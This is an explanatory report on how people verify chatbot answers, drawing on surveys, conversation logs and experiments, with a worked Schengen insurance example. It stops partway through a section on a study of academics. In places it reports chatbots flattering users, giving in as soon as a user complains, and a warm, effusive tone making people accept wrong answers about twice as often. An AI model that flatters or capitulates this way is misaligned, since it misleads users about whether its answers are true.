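# How people check AI answers, and how partial confirmation misleads them

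## What it means to check an AI answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, but some of what they write is false, so users are usually advised to check it. Employers and lawmakers also rely on checking when they adopt human oversight, which makes people responsible for noticing and correcting an AI system's errors. Checking means doing anything to find out whether a statement is true, such as opening a page that the chatbot cites, searching the web or asking for a source. How well checking protects people from errors depends on how they check and what they accept as proof.

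Suppose a British traveller asks a chatbot whether a week in Spain requires travel insurance. The chatbot replies: "Yes. Spain is in the Schengen area, and British citizens can stay there for up to 90 days without a visa. Travel insurance is mandatory for your trip. The Schengen rules set the minimum medical cover at €30,000." (The Schengen area is a group of European countries with a common visa policy.) The reply ends with a link to an official page on applying for a Schengen visa. Insurance is not mandatory for this trip, because the law requires it only of people who travel on a visa. ChatGPT made the same mistake when Which?, the British consumer organisation, asked it about travel insurance and it described insurance as mandatory for visits to Schengen states.

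Each statement in an answer that can be true or false is a claim, and this answer contains four. Suppose the cited page holds what such pages normally hold:

| Claim | True? | What the cited page contains |
|---|---|---|
| Spain is in the Schengen area | Yes | Spain, in a list of member countries |
| British citizens can stay up to 90 days without a visa | Yes | Nothing about British citizens |
| Travel insurance is mandatory for this trip | No | A rule that visa applicants must have insurance |
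| The Schengen rules set minimum medical cover at €30,000 | Yes | The same figure |

Opening the link shows that the page exists, and its heading shows that it concerns travel to the Schengen area. To check whether the page supports a particular claim, the traveller has to find the relevant passage and see whether it concerns the same people, rule and date as the claim. A supporting source states the claim or gives evidence from which it follows, while a related source is on the same topic but does not support the claim. The visa page is a supporting source for the claims about Spain and the €30,000, but only a related source for the claim that insurance is mandatory, because its rule covers visa applicants and this traveller needs no visa.

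The page is misleading because its figure matches the one in the answer. A traveller who sees €30,000 in both may well be satisfied and stop checking. The match is partial corroboration, which is evidence that fits the topic or some details of a claim but leaves the claim itself unconfirmed. It may still raise the odds that the answer is right, by an amount that depends on how often wrong answers produce the same match. The claim about the 90 days shows the opposite case, since it is true but the page doesn't support it.

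### How a chatbot attaches a source

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce likely continuations. Without web search, both the answer and any reference in it come from what the model retained in training. With web search, the system turns the question into search queries, selects some of the results, and gives the model text from those pages along with the question. The model then writes the reply, and the system displays links beside it. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation. No step guarantees that the linked page supports the sentence next to it.

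When a chatbot searches the web, its errors often begin in the search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports, then used three language models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the system had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 33%, it had answered faithfully from a page on the right topic but with different details. In 8%, the model had overridden the retrieved evidence with its prior beliefs. These shares are rough, since all three sorting models agreed on only 54.5% of cases.

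Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes one of these errors. A chatbot was asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The expected answer was 7%, from a BBC Hindi article, but the chatbot found a figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry portal and answered 10%. Anyone who opened the portal would have found the right topic and a number that fitted, so the answer could have looked reasonable. The scoring is strict, since the portal's figure may be defensible for a different scope or year, but the question was about the figure in the news.

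Readers also often can't tell which part of an answer a link supports. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) had to match each passage of an answer to its source. Only GPT-4o highlighted the passage each link supported. For GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, the researchers inferred it from the layout, where links usually sit at the end of a sentence or paragraph, and they paired text that had no link with every reference in the conversation. Readers have to make the same guesses, sometimes across many pages. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per chat, and Perplexity cited 6.

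Readers also can't tell much about a system's accuracy from how often it cites sources. In the BBC test, GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its responses and came fifth of six in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and came third. Six systems are too few to rule out a link, but these results give no reason to treat a citation as a sign that an answer is correct.

### The errors a checker faces

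Early chatbots were notorious for inventing sources. This is the easiest error to catch, because a search for the title finds nothing, and it is disappearing. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a Stanford study that reran the prompts behind 50 well-known model behaviours on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited works that do not exist. Axios, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, argues that plausible citations and mostly correct summaries get past users who would catch obvious fabrications. This is a journalist's judgement, but it is consistent with the decline in invented sources.

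In everyday use, AI answers most commonly mislead people by getting a detail wrong in a mostly right answer. Which? found that Meta's assistant gave the wrong timings and amounts when asked about compensation for delayed flights. The right to compensation does exist, so someone who did a quick search would have confirmed the general idea without checking the numbers.

Sometimes a model misreports a genuine source. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, and said it covered time-sensitive knowledge. The reference was accurate, but the paper requires questions whose answers should not change over time. Misreading was rare in the BBC test, where 49 of the 1,497 errors came from misreading a correct source and 23 from losing or misapplying a qualifier, such as turning "proposed" into "enacted". The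 BBC questions asked for one short fact from a news story. In HalluHard, which asks for detailed claims about research papers, court cases and medical guidelines, content errors far outnumber faulty references.

A different problem is that an outdated page can fully support an outdated claim. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers to the 22 questions analysed were reliable. Some presented superseded policies or figures as current, and several models presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. A checker who compares only the wording, and not the date or place, will miss both kinds of error.

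### How often the answers are wrong

Published error rates for leading models run from 2% to more than half, mostly because they count different things. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, within hours, 2%. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, put the model's hallucination rate at 51%. A gap that wide almost certainly comes from different definitions of hallucination.

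The firm's definition is exact. Its test consists of difficult factual questions, 3,000 of them in the current version, and according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* the hallucination rate is

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it gave wrong answers to only 15% of all the questions. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures can't be compared directly with the 51% for GPT-6 Astra, because the firm that runs the test had since removed questions that had become too easy for the models. Accuracy, the share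 of all questions answered correctly, is a separate score. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on accuracy in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

AI models do better on easy questions. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which repeats simple problems in arithmetic, reading and logic and gives credit only if a model is right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned credit for 92.4% of question families, so it failed at least once on roughly one family in thirteen. The chance that any single answer is wrong is lower than that. When one correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

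Web search reduces chatbots' errors but doesn't eliminate them. The best chatbot in the BBC test, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right option 95.6% of the time. But people seldom give a chatbot five options to choose from, and when Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy across the six systems fell from 86.9% to about 71%. Accuracy was lower still on questions that contained a subtle false premise. GPT-5 got 19% of them right, and Grok 4, the best system, got 70%. On HalluHard, which uses deliberately obscure questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had a hallucination rate of 30%, averaged over four fields. Outside coding, this rate is the share of claims that had a faulty reference or content that the reference didn't support. In the research questions, unsupported content was about four times as common as faulty references. Both tests date from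 early 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones they covered.

The chance that a particular answer is wrong depends on the question, so none of these figures measures it. Even with the same chatbot, that chance is very different for a simple sum and an obscure point of law.

### The steps of a check

A check has four steps. The person decides whether to check and which claim to test, searches for evidence, judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and then accepts, corrects or rejects the answer or looks further. The traveller could fail at any step, for example by never doubting the answer, testing the €30,000 instead of the word "mandatory", assuming the visa rule covers all visitors, or noticing the discrepancy but trusting the chatbot anyway.

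Judging the claims takes the most work. To test their automatic grader, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates extract and assess just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. This took about ten hours, or about five minutes a claim, which is longer than most people spend on a chatbot's reply. The two still disagreed on whether the source supported the claim in 7.5% of cases.

The catch rate is the chance that a person who checks a wrong answer finds that it is wrong. It covers searching and judging, so the protection that checking gives is a product:

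chance of correcting a wrong answer = chance of checking it × catch rate × chance of acting on the finding.

With invented but unremarkable values of 50%, 50% and 90%, the person corrects fewer than one wrong answer in four.

Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, as when the traveller believes that insurance is compulsory. Underreliance is rejecting one that is right, as the traveller would by distrusting the whole reply and applying for a needless visa. According to the second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow incorrect automated advice because they miss the signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Researchers need to measure both failures together, because a person can avoid overreliance by rejecting every answer, or underreliance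 by accepting every answer, without telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How researchers study checking

The error rates above come from tests of models that involved no users. Even the "fact-checker" and "claim believer" in the study by Vykopal and colleagues were prompt templates that a script sent to the chatbots. Evidence about people comes from four other kinds of study, though each has gaps.

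Surveys collect people's own accounts of what they do and think. The consumer group Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025 and found that more than half used AI to search the web, and that about half of those users trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. A survey can describe a whole population, but it relies on what people remember or are willing to admit, and many will overstate how often they check because checking is respectable.

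Conversation logs record what people typed and what the chatbot replied. They show real behaviour on a very large scale, including when people ask for a source or challenge an answer. They don't record searches in another browser tab, so people may have done a lot of checking even when nobody questions anything in the log.

In observational studies, researchers watch people work, often by recording the screen and asking them to think aloud. This is the best way to see which page someone opened, how long they stayed and what they took from it. But samples are small, and people who know they are being watched probably take more care.

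Experiments assign people at random to different conditions, so researchers can tell what caused a difference. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), for example, compares people who used a chatbot with people who searched the web themselves. Researchers can also plant errors in the answers, and because they know which claims are false, they can measure overreliance, underreliance and the catch rate directly. But experiments don't fully reflect everyday use, because participants work on questions they did not choose, with little at stake, and often see far more errors than a current chatbot would make.

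## How often people check

In surveys, nearly all chatbot users say they check answers sometimes, but few say they check every time. Researchers who record what people do generally find less checking than people report, although each recording method misses some kinds of checks.

How often people check AI answers matters because so many people now get answers from AI. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots and that 60% read AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. More US adults expect AI to hurt society than to help it, but someone with that view can still accept a chatbot's answer about train times without checking it. Researchers therefore have to ask about checking directly.

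### What people say

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Of the respondents, 94.7% checked answers some of the time, 3.9% never did, and 1.4% always did. They came from the online panel of the polling company YouGov, and the researchers balanced the sample by age, sex, race and education.

The questions probably partly explain the size of the middle group. The researchers asked how often people used each of seven ways to check an answer, from "never" to "always". The seven were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, seeing what other people had written, comparing several chatbots, asking the chatbot how confident it was, talking to an expert, and talking to a friend, colleague or relative. The researchers didn't ask how often people checked overall, so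 they presumably combined the seven answers. If so, someone who rarely discusses an answer with a friend and never uses the other methods counts as checking some of the time, as does someone who searches the web after every answer but never asks an expert.

The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other internet users had said. People were least likely to compare chatbots or ask for a confidence rating.

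Warren and colleagues also asked people why they check, and allowed several reasons. The most common were to make sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) and to make sure before passing them on (52.2%). People also checked to test how accurate the AI was (39.8%) and because the subject was important (38.9%). The importance of the subject also affected how much people wanted to know when the chatbot was unsure. For medical questions, 79% thought this was important, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and trips.

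On a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, respondents averaged 3.41 for the statement "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy." They averaged 3.12 for a statement that they don't check unless the information seems obviously false. Different people may have agreed with each statement, but the averages suggest that respondents as a group didn't check routinely.

Most of them had reason to check, since about 81% had noticed false or inaccurate chatbot answers in the previous 30 days. Others may have received such answers without noticing. Still, 45% were "quite" or "extremely" confident that they could tell whether an answer was accurate.

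*Fluency should raise the standard of proof* (Neely, 2026) summarises a poll of 1,500 AI users in the United States and Britain, run by the security company F-Secure in April 2026. Seventy per cent checked answers only sometimes, rarely or never, so only about three in ten checked more often than "sometimes". This is compatible with the 94.7%, because both figures include people who rarely check. The poll also found that 59.7% of heavy users who turned to AI for many purposes accepted answers without checking them, against 28.6% of those who used it only for low-stakes tasks. F-Secure sells protection against online threats and has an interest in alarming results, so these numbers deserve less weight than those from the academic survey.

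The German-language study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) found far more people who claim to check everything. It surveyed 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of these, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. The researchers recruited participants through their own university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter were students, who may be more used to verifying sources than most people. The survey also showed participants an example of a chatbot making something up. Some said they immediately lost trust, and the example may have made others more likely to describe themselves as careful.

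Some of the people who said they always verify everything also admitted that they relied on chatbot summaries without checking them, so "always" in a survey can't mean every answer. They may have answered sincerely, because someone who thinks of checking as looking up facts may not think of a summary as something to check, even though it also contains claims that can be false.

Ryser and colleagues cite two larger surveys that found less checking. In a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. EY, another accounting firm, found that fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content, and only 27% did in Germany. An employee who checks only the figures for a board meeting could truthfully report both checking AI answers and relying on them unchecked, so a survey can find a majority for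 either statement.

Few people checked chatbots' answers even about their health, according to the one survey that looked at this. In May 2024, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 English speakers from several countries about the past year. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information, 12 (19%) had cross-checked what it told them. The figure was 49.5% for search engines and 36% for social media.

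This gap doesn't prove that people are more careless with chatbots. Almost everyone in the survey had used a search engine for health information, probably many times, and each search gave them another chance to cross-check. A search engine also returns a list of pages, so comparing sources takes little extra effort. With only 63 chatbot users in the survey, sampling error alone means the chatbot figure could be anywhere from roughly 11% to 30%.

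Some people may also have skipped the check because they didn't plan to act on the answer. Thirty of the 63 followed the chatbot's advice, a lower share than for search engines or health websites. But only 12 people cross-checked, so at least 18 of those 30 followed a chatbot's health advice without cross-checking it. Those who checked mostly used a Google search or a reputable health site. None mentioned asking a doctor or nurse, although that was the most common way of checking information from search engines.

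### What people type back

Conversation logs record what users typed, so they don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers from two public collections, each answer paired with the user's next message. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users chose to post, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to give to researchers.

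A language model sorted the users' replies, first setting aside those that did not respond to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning anything.

Asking for support means requesting evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" Disputing means saying that the answer is wrong or proposing a different one, whether or not the user is right. A reply that did both counted as a dispute.

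Disputes appear to be more common than requests for support. After users accepted an answer, 8.2% of their next replies asked for support and 10.1% disputed the answer. Both became more likely once the user had questioned something, especially disputes, which made up 34.6% of the replies that followed a dispute. If these rates held throughout, there would be about two requests for support for every three disputes, which would divide the 28.7% into roughly 12% requests and 17% disputes. This is an estimate from the pattern of successive replies, not a direct count.

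Only the smaller part, the requests for support, is clearly checking. A user who corrects the chatbot by writing that the deadline is Monday, not Friday, may have just looked it up or may be relying on memory. Requests for support are often weak checks because they send the user back to the system that made the claim. Asking "Are you sure?" brings in no outside evidence unless the chatbot finds some.

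The rate of questioning also varied widely between conversations, so the average of 28.7% describes few of them well. Biswas and Lin looked separately at 18,847 conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers. In the most sceptical tenth of these, the user questioned at least 70.6% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of technical help conversations, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing.

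In the logs, users who had questioned one chatbot answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of that gap exists because some conversations involve a lot of questioning throughout, perhaps due to the person or the task. Questioning one answer has a much smaller effect on whether the user questions the next. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, the estimates ranged from 2.9 points less likely to 7.6 points more likely, depending on the method and on how long the conversations were.

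The wording of an answer is a poor predictor of whether the user will question it. Biswas and Lin tried to predict this from features such as links, hedges and appeals to experts, and scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation were slightly better, at 0.59. There is also little sign that people stopped questioning answers as the models improved. In WildChat, the rate of questioning was 20.1% for a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, though the users and their tasks may also have differed.

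These logs can understate checking because they don't include outside searches. Someone who spends ten minutes on a government website and returns with a new question counts as having accepted the answer. The logs also leave out every answer the user didn't reply to, including the last one in most conversations. This is a serious gap because people often type nothing more once they have what they came for, or when they leave to check it. The logs can also overstate checking, since people may be more likely to post conversations in which they argued with the chatbot.

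The model's sorting was also imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with the model on 89% of the replies it marked as requests for support and 92% of those it marked as disputes, but only 81% of those it marked as acceptances. Nobody measured how many requests or disputes the model missed.

The conversations also date from 2023 to 2025, and few of the recorded answers included a source that users could open. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or reports, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Some links that users saw on screen are probably missing from the records. Even so, many of these users would have had to ask for a source or search for one before they could check it, whereas chatbots with web search now cite pages in most of their answers.

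### How often people open the sources

The simplest way to check an answer that comes with links is to open one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how often 12 undergraduates opened links. The students put set questions to nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, such as why leaves change colour in the fall and whether renewable energy or carbon capture is more effective against climate change. The researchers told the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but didn't mention references.

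The students mostly ignored the references. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates of the nine systems, they moved the cursor over references only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. They were still satisfied with the answers, mostly rating them above four out of five, and they often agreed with an answer without looking at any reference. They did this even with Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated least accurate.

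It is unclear whether the 12% is a share of answers or of references. If it is answers, the students opened a source for about one answer in eight. If it is references, they opened about one source per answer on average, since ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer in the researchers' own tests. The second reading suggests considerably more care, because one well-chosen page can be enough to test a claim.

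The students were told to judge accuracy, which should have made them check more than usual. But they had little at stake, and they may have known enough to judge the answer about autumn leaves without help. Cursor movements also don't show everything people do, such as reading the name of a website beside a sentence. The study included only 12 students and used chatbots from mid-2025, so it can't give a reliable rate for the public. It shows that people can set out to judge an answer and still leave most of its sources unopened.

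This may also explain why reviewing sources ranks so high in the survey by Warren and colleagues. Someone who glances at the list and recognises a newspaper or a government department may well feel they have reviewed the sources. Hovering is similar, because a preview often can't show whether the page supports the claim. The researchers also interviewed eight young chatbot users, who valued sources highly but didn't always open them. One said she would click on a source, but in a rush "I probably would not want to", because of the extra work.

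### Why the figures differ

The studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because they count different things.

| Study | Who or what it covers | What counts as a check | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 1,000 US users | Any of seven acts, by people's own account | People | 94.7% sometimes, 1.4% always |
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 users, mostly German or Swiss | Verifying, by people's own account | People | 51% selectively, 38% always |
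| F-Secure, as reported by Neely | 1,500 US and UK users | Checking, by people's own account | People | 70% sometimes, rarely or never |
| Yun and Bickmore | 63 users of chatbots for health | Any cross-check in the past year | People | 19% |
| Biswas and Lin | 368,644 replies in logs | Asking for support or disputing the answer | Replies to checkable answers | 28.7% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students, nine chatbots | Clicking a reference | Answers or references | About 12% at most |

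Most of the difference arises because the surveys count people while the logs count replies. An imaginary user asks a chatbot 100 questions in a month and replies to 60 of the answers. She checks 12 answers by searching the web for eight, opening a cited page for three, and asking "Are you sure?" about one. Warren and colleagues would place her among the 94.7% who check some of the time, and in the F-Secure poll she would probably answer "rarely". A log would show one request for support in 60 replies, which is less than 2%. A record of clicks on cited pages would show 3%, although she checks 12% of her answers.

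Even 12% overstates how much she checks, because an answer usually contains several claims. If each of her 100 answers contains four claims and each check covers one of them, she has checked 12 claims out of 400, or 3%. None of the six studies counts claims. All the surveys would count the traveller who confirms that Spain is in the Schengen area as having checked the answer, even if he never looked into whether insurance was mandatory.

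The definition of a check matters almost as much. A third of the people in the F-Secure poll had asked AI to fact-check AI. Warren and colleagues include asking the chatbot how confident it is among their seven methods, and Biswas and Lin count just asking "Are you sure?" None of these requires opening a source. A stricter definition, such as finding a page and reading the relevant passage, would lower every figure in the table, though nobody knows by how much.

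Surveys probably overstate how often people check because they rely on self-report, as contradictions in the answers that Ryser and colleagues collected suggest. Records of behaviour tend to understate it because they miss any checking outside the window they cover. The true rate per answer is therefore probably lower than people claim and higher than any single record shows.

How often people check also depends on the task. The same person may verify a drug dose but accept a recipe without checking, so a study of medical questions and a study of general knowledge would give different rates even if they counted in the same way. This makes a single national figure less useful. An employer who wants to know whether staff check AI-written contracts would learn little from a survey that combines results for contracts and holiday plans.

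Protection against errors depends on how often people check the answers that are wrong, which none of these studies measured. If the imaginary user checked wrong answers at the same low rate as right ones, found the error in half of the wrong answers she checked, and acted on 90% of the errors she found, she would correct about 5% of all the wrong answers. She would correct more if her 12 checks fell mainly on wrong answers, which depends on whether something about a wrong answer prompts her to check it.

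## What makes people check, and what they let pass

Nobody has time to check every claim in every answer, so people choose which ones to check. Someone who chooses well can find many errors with few checks. People seem to choose mainly by habit, by what is at stake, and by whether something in the answer clashes with what they know. Habit and stakes have little to do with whether a particular answer is wrong. A clash is a better sign of an error, but it seldom arises on unfamiliar subjects, where people most need a warning.

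### When a check is worth the effort

A check costs time, and it saves time only if the answer is wrong and the person finds the error. It therefore pays when

suspected error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check.

The suspected error rate is how likely the person thinks the answer is to be wrong. The loss is how much harm the error would do if it went unnoticed. The rule assumes that people act on the errors they find.

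Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot which form a supplier has to fill in. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong. The official guidance is hard to read, so she would find an error only half the time, and using the wrong form would waste an hour. Checking would save her 5% × 50% × 60 minutes, or 1.5 minutes on average. If the check takes two minutes, it is reasonable to skip it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of an error, the average saving is three minutes and she should check. Checking saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above about 6.7%.

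| Suspected error rate | Catch rate | Loss | Average saving | Cost of check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 60 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
| 10% | 50% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 5% | 90% | 60 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 5% | 50% | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 10% | 50% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | No |

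The last row is based on the five minutes per claim that Fan and colleagues' postgraduates needed. When checking takes that long, many everyday claims aren't worth a careful check, so a low rate of checking doesn't prove that people are careless.

The rule applies to each claim separately. The traveller can find the €30,000 on the cited page in seconds, but a mistake in that figure would hardly matter if he needs no insurance. The claim that insurance is mandatory takes longer to check, because he has to work out who the insurance requirement covers. If that claim is wrong, though, he may buy a policy he doesn't need. The loss can also fall on someone else, such as a client, and a worker who considers only her own time will then check too little.

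The rule's weak point is the suspected error rate. The office worker knows roughly how long a check takes and how burdensome an hour of rework would be, but she can't see how likely this answer is to be wrong. If the true chance were 20%, a check would save her six minutes on average, three times as long as the check takes. She would still skip it if she suspected the chance was only 5%. Experience may not correct her estimate, because an undiscovered error looks to her like a right answer.

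### Where suspicion comes from

Researchers know little about how people form this suspicion, because they rarely measure it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people using AI for a task. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI, but only two examined whether people were sceptical of it. In the rest, a change in reliance could have come from more doubt, better checking or something else.

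The review separates doubt prompted by the answer itself from doubt prompted by its subject. People may doubt an answer because it is implausible or contradicts something they know, for example, or because it involves citations or policy details, which they know chatbots often get wrong. None of the studies compared a riskier subject with a safer one, so it is unclear whether people actually become more suspicious when a question is about medicine or law, although many say they do.

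*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) reports a survey of 153 frequent users, mostly students in computing and engineering. Of these, 68% said they always verify factual content, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. The most common reasons for doubt were mistakes in mathematics and invented references. Some people also mentioned answers that were confident but wrong, and chatbots that gave in as soon as the user complained.

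Some of these warning signs are out of date. The newest models almost never invent references and rarely fail at simple arithmetic. Someone who has learned to look for those errors will see nothing wrong with an answer that cites a real visa rule but applies it to a traveller it doesn't cover.

People may also be less suspicious of work that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced an output such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in those conversations gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

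The difference is small, and polish may not be the cause. Anthropic acknowledges that people can test code by running it outside the chat, and that facts may matter less in designing an app than in writing a legal analysis. In the logs Biswas and Lin studied, features of an answer such as links and hedges barely predicted whether users would question it.

### Who checks when half the answers are wrong

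The most detailed experiment on when people check AI answers is *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). Its 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot's answers were right for three of the questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

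The questions were obscure, and for each one the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the web search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was in which year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, when France did so. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for internet access without calling it a basic human right.

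Most people either searched on every question or never searched. Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page (not a chatbot or an AI summary) for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. Those who searched found nearly all their sources themselves, as the chatbot had linked only about 1% of the ordinary pages they opened.

People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, whether by opening ordinary pages, opening AI pages or sending the chatbot another message. A modest difference is still possible, because only the 54 people whose searching varied from answer to answer could show whether wrong answers led to more searches. But the result provides no evidence that people sense which answers need checking. It also suggests that the imaginary user in the previous section, who checked right and wrong answers at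 the same rate, was a fair model.

Trust in chatbots predicted checking better than anything else the researchers measured. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages and somewhat less likely to consult other AI tools, but more likely to send further messages to the chatbot that had given the answer. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so the checking may have lowered trust. Someone who had just looked up six answers and found several wrong would probably report less trust.

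After each question, the researchers also asked people how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot, which is close to a direct measure of suspicion. When people thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they opened ordinary pages more often and were much more likely to reject its answer. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right. Here too, what they found by searching may have influenced their difficulty ratings.

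The table shows how each factor was related to checking and to choosing the right answer, after the researchers had allowed for the others.

| Factor | Opening an ordinary web page | Accuracy when the chatbot was right | Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | Less likely | Higher | Lower |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | More likely | Lower | Higher |
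| Feeling familiar with the topic | No clear link | Higher | Lower |
| Knowing more AI terms | No clear link | No clear link | Higher |
| Warm chatbot | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
| Opening more AI pages | Not applicable | Higher | No clear link |
| Opening more ordinary pages | Not applicable | No clear link | No clear link |

Trust and a feeling of familiarity mostly made people accept answers, whether right or wrong. People who knew more AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", did better on wrong answers and not clearly worse on right ones. People also rated their confidence in their own answer after each question, and higher confidence went with the same pattern. People who knew more AI terms didn't check noticeably more often, so they may have judged what they found more carefully.

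Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting another AI tool because people who opened more AI pages were more accurate overall. But that link appeared when the chatbot was right, and was weaker and not statistically significant when it was wrong. A second AI tool that agrees with a correct answer may reassure people enough to accept it, but this experiment doesn't show that consulting one helps them catch errors. People also weren't more accurate on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual, so the overall link seems to reflect a difference between people who tend to use such tools and people who don't.

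Opening more ordinary pages was not clearly linked to accuracy in either case. But people probably search more when they find a question hard, and the researchers deliberately chose wrong answers that a search was likely to turn up, so this doesn't mean that searching is useless.

### What a friendly tone changes

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot's manner affects people's judgement by randomly assigning each participant to a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

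When the answer was wrong, people's odds of choosing it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one, although the data are compatible with anything from a very small increase to an almost fourfold one. The chatbot's tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers, only seven people mentioned the tone, and four of them said it put them off.

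Warmth may make people agree more with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. The estimated effect was almost as large for right answers, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version did not clearly choose fewer correct answers than people using the neutral one, possibly because some who rejected the neutral chatbot's error picked another wrong option. Tone plausibly influences what people let pass, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people don't check more where the errors are.

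### What academics check, put off and let pass

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics (eleven doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers) use chatbots for tasks they had already planned, including finding literature, summarising papers and looking for research methods. Each participant worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud and sharing their screen, then answered interview questions. The researchers had told participants that the study was about seeking information, without mentioning checking.

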